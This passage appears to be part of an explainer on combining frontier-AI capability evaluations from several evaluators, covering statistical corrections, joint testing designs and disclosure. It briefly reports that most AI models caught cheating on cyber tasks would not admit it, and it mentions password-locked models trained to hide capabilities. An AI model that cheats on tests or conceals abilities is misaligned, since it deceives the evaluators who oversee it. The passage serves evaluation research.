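The estimate is 40.5% in both rows, but the developer should add protections only in the second. Leaving out shared error can therefore lead to the wrong decision even when the estimate is as good as possible.

Developers have acted on this kind of reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because new models had set off early warnings, or because they couldn't rule out that further tests would show that a model exceeded a threshold.

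When the target is maximum performance, there is a separate argument for following the highest credible result, because averaging in the lower scores would hide an ability that someone has already demonstrated. If an audit confirms the institute's 50%, which has a standard error of 4 points, that result alone gives an 89% chance that the model can score above 45%.

But always taking the maximum is a bad rule, because the highest of several noisy results is biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose a model can really solve 35% of the tasks, and each evaluator has an independent error of 5 points. One evaluator has a 2% chance of getting a result above 45%. With ten evaluators, the chance that at least one does is 21%, although the model is no more dangerous. A developer who knew the rule would have a reason to invite fewer evaluators.

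Taking the maximum also gives accurate evaluators little influence. Arbuzov points out that in an auction with ten bidders, one who knew an item's exact value would make the highest bid only if the other nine all guessed too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A perfectly accurate evaluator among ten would give the highest estimate just as rarely, so the result would nearly always come from one whose estimate was too high, perhaps because of a lenient grader or a leaked answer. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace an audit, because most of the five models that AISI caught cheating on cyber tasks wouldn't admit it (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

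False alarms also cause harm. Strict filters can block security staff and biologists with good reasons to use a model, and developers may start to ignore warnings that keep proving wrong. If the threshold already includes a safety margin, taking the maximum counts the same caution twice.

A reasonable compromise is to let a high result override the average only if it measures the right target, passes an audit and stays above the threshold after the analyst subtracts a margin for chance. A high result that fails any of these tests is still a good reason to rerun that evaluator's set-up on fresh tasks. If no result overrides the average, the developer can use the combined estimate, accounting for shared error and stating the downsides openly.

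### Leaving one evaluator out

The simplest check is to leave out one evaluator, predict its result from the others, and measure the error. The table shows this for the invented example. The uncorrected prediction is the average of the other two reported results. The corrected prediction subtracts each of those two evaluators' effects from its result before averaging, then adds the effect of the evaluator left out. The effects are −8 points for the developer, +2 for the tester and +6 for the institute.

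| Evaluator left out | Reported | Uncorrected prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | 46% | 34% |
| Tester | 42% | 40% | 43% |
| Institute | 50% | 36% | 45% |

The corrections lower the typical error from 12 points to 4, so they seem to capture real evaluator effects. This is a valid test only because the analyst estimated the effects from other models. If the analyst had calculated them from these three results, the corrected predictions would have matched those results exactly, whether or not the effects were real.

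An analyst with results for many models can also compare the average with a single evaluator. The analyst picks the evaluator that looks best on the older models, then checks whether that evaluator or the average better predicts a third party's results on the newer ones. Testing on newer models avoids choosing the best evaluator in hindsight.

Leaving evaluators out and predicting their results from the others' can't detect errors that all the evaluators share, and it can penalise the best evaluator. If an institute finds a better way to elicit hacking ability, its results will be hard to predict from the others', and an analyst who dropped the institute for that reason would discard the most useful result.

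### Predicting a result before it arrives

A stricter check is to publish a prediction interval for a new evaluator's result before that evaluator reports, making the interval wide enough to allow for chance in the new test. Over many predictions, about 95% of results should fall inside the 95% intervals. A few successes are weak evidence, because an analyst whose intervals contained only 73% of results in the long run, as the Senate polls' did, would still get five out of five about one time in five.

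OpenAI has tried something similar for misbehaviour in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

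Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. For misbehaviour whose rate had changed by at least half, it beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. An analyst who combines evaluators' results should likewise compare the predictions with a simple alternative, such as the best single evaluator's last result, rather than rely on a high correlation.

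Williams and colleagues also investigated why their predictions failed by having GPT-5.4 continue real GPT-5.4 conversations in the simulation and comparing the results with actual use. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. But they used the same automated graders for the predictions and the outcomes, so a grader that missed half of all misbehaviour would have halved both figures without making the predictions look any worse. A new evaluator that uses the same autograder or tasks as the old ones provides an equally weak check.

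### Comparing old estimates with later ones

Of these checks, only later and better elicitation can show that all the evaluators were wrong. Testing models with a deliberately hidden ability can give an answer sooner, but that answer may not hold for natural abilities. The table shows a hypothetical comparison in which a stronger team reran the original tasks a year later on the saved weights of three models.

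| Model | Original combined estimate | Institute's original result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| Second | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| Third | 30% | 37% | 45% |

The combined estimate was 11 points too low on average, and the institute's result was about 6 points too low. The institute's result alone would have been a better estimate of maximum performance, because all the evaluators erred in the same direction and the institute erred least. With only three models, this finding is tentative and the size of the institute's advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 10.5 points.

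The analyst should audit the later successes as carefully as the original ones, since the tasks may have leaked in the meantime. If researchers retest only models they suspect of having hidden abilities, the original estimates will look less accurate than they were. Retesting all the models, or a random sample of them, would avoid this.

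## Designing joint tests that make correction possible

Until now, the analyst has had to work with results that evaluators produced separately. Evaluators who plan a test together can learn much more, because they can change one possible cause of disagreement at a time.

Suppose evaluators A and B choose several anchor models and a set of tasks that neither has used for tuning. First, both run every model on every task with the same set-up, including the scaffold, prompt, token budget and model version. Each then repeats the tests with the best set-up it can build. Finally, they exchange transcripts, and each runs its grader on all of them. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every evaluator tests every model on every task. The design fits the advice from NAAIMES, the network of government testers, to grade all outputs the same way but fix or tune prompts depending on the goal.

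In this invented example, B's grader marks all the transcripts except where the table mentions A's.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Result for one model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both with the fixed set-up | Execution: hosting, software versions and mistakes | A gets 40%, B gets 41% |
| Each evaluator's best set-up against the fixed one | What its own elicitation adds | A gains 6 points, B gains 14 |
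| A's grader and B's grader on the same transcripts | Grading | A's grader is 3 points stricter |
| The same gaps on other anchor models | How much the effects depend on the model | The total gap varies by about 5 points |

If A and B had each published only their best result with their own grader, readers would have seen 43% and 55%. The crossed design splits that 12-point gap into 8 points from elicitation, 3 from grading and 1 from execution. An analyst estimating maximum performance should treat the 8 points as ability that A failed to bring out. An analyst estimating standard performance can ignore those 8 points and use the fixed results, which nearly agree.

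Someone still has to read the transcripts to find faulty tasks, which are a source of shared error.

### How many tasks and models

As in the earlier paired comparisons, when two evaluators run the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree add uncertainty to the gap between their scores. Suppose they disagree on 20% of tasks, about equally in each direction. With n shared tasks, the gap has a standard error of about √(0.20/n), which is 2 percentage points for 500 tasks. If each evaluator instead used n separate tasks and the model solved about half of each set, the standard error would be √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), and each evaluator would need 1,250 tasks for the same precision.

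That covers one model. If the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, an analyst needs about six models to bring the standard error of the average gap down to 2 points (5/√6), even with unlimited tasks. With limited tasks, both sources of error count:

standard error of the average gap = √((5² + s²) / number of models)

Here s is the standard error, in points, of the gap for one model. The table shows four ways each evaluator could allocate 3,000 runs.

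| Anchor models | Tasks per model | Standard error of the average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 100 | 1.2 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. If B's scaffold lacks a tool that certain tasks need, B will fail those tasks with every model, and adding models won't make up for a small, unrepresentative set of tasks. There may also not be 30 models good enough at hacking to be worth testing. Six to twelve models with a few hundred tasks each seems a reasonable aim. With only six, the estimate of the spread between models is uncertain, so the 95% interval is about ±5.7 points instead of the ±4.3 calculated from the standard error alone.

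### The 2024 pilot

Government institutes came closest to this design in their first joint exercise, which used easy general benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, in late 2024. (The network has since become NAAIMES.)

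| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The Singapore and US scores were furthest apart on GSM8K at first, even though both institutes had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how many tokens the model had for reasoning. Correcting this raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute spent extra time on its prompt and had the model reason step by step, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's.

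These gaps directly measure evaluator effects. The first comes mostly from execution and the second from elicitation. But only one model was tested, so we can't tell whether the American prompt would help other models as much, and neither benchmark tests a dangerous capability.

### The third joint exercise

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, which the network published that July, tested agents, including on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

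AISI led the hacking tests and ran them with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The American centre is not among the listed participants, although the exercise used its version of Cybench. The agents were two open-weight models, which the report calls only E and F. They attempted 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the Intercode collection. In the baseline, each model had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running Python and command-line instructions. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

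| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8% with two alternative prompts; F fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Temperature | Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut E's Intercode score by about two-fifths; F changed little |
| Tools | Removing either tool lowered success slightly, with E hurt most by losing the command line |
| Token limit | Doubling it to 5 million produced almost no extra successes |
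| Repeated attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

The overall statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts, but it estimated one average effect across both models and both benchmarks. E's success rate on Intercode probably did fall for those 79 tasks. The falls were 5.5 and 4.7 points, and the difference between two ten-attempt averages has a standard error of at most about 2 points, since the success rate varied between attempts with a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points.

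The temperature result is harder to interpret. The summary of key findings lists F as the sensitive model, but the detailed results and statistical analysis point to E, so the two are probably swapped in the summary. F, unlike E, also ran with settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words, so the exercise can't show whether the models themselves differ in sensitivity or only in their settings. A fixed set-up has to specify every sampling setting, not just the temperature.

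When a tool was missing, the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line, but these used far more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased E's token use about 13-fold and F's about 120-fold. A tight token budget could therefore turn a small difference in tools into a large difference in scores.

E ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the token limit didn't help because E mostly repeated itself. Newer models make much better use of large token budgets on hacking tasks, so this result is not a good reason to copy the 2.5 million limit. E had mixed results across attempts on 49% of Intercode tasks, and F on 57%, so counting a task as solved after any success would raise both models' scores.

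### Faults and disagreements between judges

Software faults may have lowered the scores. On Intercode, a search for error messages found signs of a fault in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. Both models failed another task all ten times, probably because the test machine couldn't download a file that an ordinary browser could.

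Singapore's institute led the other half of the exercise, which tested in nine languages whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud. Two language models judged the transcripts, which people also labelled. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a single correction for leniency would have made the Mandarin results less accurate.

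The human labels have a design problem too. Each institute labelled one to three languages, so a strict institute would look the same as a language in which the models behave badly. Some annotators also gave a pass or fail where others marked a case as impossible to judge. Only the English labels were checked by several other institutes. If two institutes had labelled a shared sample in English, the network could have estimated how strict each was and adjusted their other labels.

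### Did any institute repeat another's runs?

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes did. The published results of the third exercise don't show whether more than one did. Seah and colleagues write that baseline runs helped to keep the set-ups consistent across institutes, which suggests that more than one institute may have run them. But the report doesn't give separate baseline scores for each institute or identify which institute tested which variation, and its statistical analysis of the hacking results has no term for the institute. If one institute ran the baseline and another ran the new prompts, part of the apparent prompt effect could be an evaluator effect.

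Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests. South Korea separately ran one of the same models at 11 temperatures, but the main findings don't compare the two countries' scores.

If the original logs record who ran each baseline, the network could still compare the institutes, but only imprecisely. With only two models and effects that vary by 5 points between models, the average gap would have a standard error of at least 3.5 points. A new exercise with more models would be better, and the network may have an opportunity to run one, since UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

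### Borrowing from proficiency testing

Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water routinely check one another through proficiency testing. An organiser divides a sample into identical portions and sends one to each laboratory, which measures it in its usual way. The organiser then gives each laboratory a score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / acceptable standard deviation

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. It may come from a more accurate method, from a sample with known contents, or from the participants' own results. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 requires action.

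Suppose the organiser scores the GSM8K results this way, with the middle result as the assigned value and 2 points as the acceptable standard deviation. Singapore's first result gets −2.5, which is a warning, while the UK gets 0 and the US 0.8. After Singapore's correction, the middle result rises to 96.2% and the UK's score drops to −0.7, although the UK changed nothing, because a score based on the participants' results measures only how far an evaluator is from its peers.

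The organiser of a joint test can give every AI evaluator an identical sample by distributing the weights of an open model. It is harder to set the assigned value, against which each evaluator's result is compared, because no reference method measures a model's maximum performance. A password-locked model, which is trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password, could supply a known answer because the organiser can measure its performance with the password.

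The scoring rule would also have to change. A z-score penalises high results as much as low ones, which is right when all evaluators use the same fixed set-up and should get the same answer. But if each evaluator uses its own best set-up, a z-score could fail the one that is best at elicitation. The organiser could instead audit the highest result and score the others by how far they fall below it. The organiser should also hide the model's name and write new tasks for each round, so that evaluators can't look up the expected score or tune their scaffolds to old tasks.

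### Secret tasks and closed models

Evaluators keep many dangerous-capability tasks secret because the tasks could help attackers or leak into training data. Sharing them also lets a rival tune its scaffold to them. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with only a cryptographic hash of each answer, so that anyone can check an answer without seeing the correct one. This suits capture-the-flag tasks, whose answers are long random strings. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because anyone could hash all the options and see which one matches, and it doesn't help when the question itself is hazardous.

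Another approach is to run the test in a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a trial of this at Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, with AVERI and Singapore's institute as the outside evaluators. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the trial, the evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights, and DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. This addresses a complaint in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly.

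Two evaluators, A and B, could use the same method to run each other's secret tasks. But if B can't read the transcripts from A's tasks, it can't find out why its scaffold failed, and the institutes found the GSM8K fault by reading transcripts together. A and B could address this by debugging on a few harmless tasks before running the secret ones.

Joint tests of closed models require the developer's cooperation to ensure that every evaluator gets the same version with the same safeguards. If the developer refuses, the evaluators can use open models instead, although the effects measured there may not carry over to closed models.

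### Cost, updates and retired models

If three evaluators each run six models on 500 tasks with two set-ups, they need 18,000 runs. At $10 each, roughly the average for AISI's attempts with a 50 million token limit, the runs would cost $180,000 before staff costs. Using 100 tasks would reduce this to $36,000 and raise the standard error of the average gap only from 2.2 to 2.7 points. Time may be a tighter limit than money. Seah and colleagues tried only two variations each of the prompt and the tools because the models took so long to finish the tasks.

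Developers can also update a hosted model during a test. To catch this, evaluators should test in the same week, record the exact version and provider, and repeat a few tasks at the end to see whether the results have changed.

When a developer withdraws an anchor model, evaluators can still regrade stored transcripts but can't run new tests on it. They can compare their current set-ups using any other models they share, but changes over time become harder to track. If a group replaces all six anchor models at once and the gap between two evaluators widens, the cause could be a change in a set-up or the new models. Replacing only two models per round leaves four in common with the previous round. Developers could help by keeping anchor models available to evaluators after withdrawing them from the public.

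### What evaluators could publish

Members of the network agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what information to share as an open question. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, suggests three levels of disclosure for biology tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would get the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts and agencies would also get detailed methods and full threat models. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would go only to those who need them, such as the developer. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, proposes similar levels and adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer.

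Correcting for evaluator effects requires very little sensitive information. Evaluators could give each task an arbitrary number and publish a table of passes and failures by task, model, evaluator and set-up. Outside analysts could fit the statistical models from earlier sections to that table without learning what any task involves. Evaluators could describe the tests using STREAM, the reporting standard for biology and chemistry evaluations.

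If even a model's success rate is too sensitive to release, two evaluators, A and B, can publish only how often their results disagree. Suppose they report that the model passed 12% of 500 tasks only with A and 8% only with B. Readers can calculate that A's success rate is 4 points higher than B's, with a standard error of 2 points. They learn little about how dangerous the model is, because its success rate with A could be anywhere from 12% to 92%.

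Elicitation methods are the most contentious item. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to make them public, but there wasn't enough agreement to recommend it, because a better scaffold can also help an attacker. The Forum suggests that evaluators could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation. Hours don't measure the quality of the work, so evaluators should also publish how much better each anchor model scored with their best set-up than with the fixed one.
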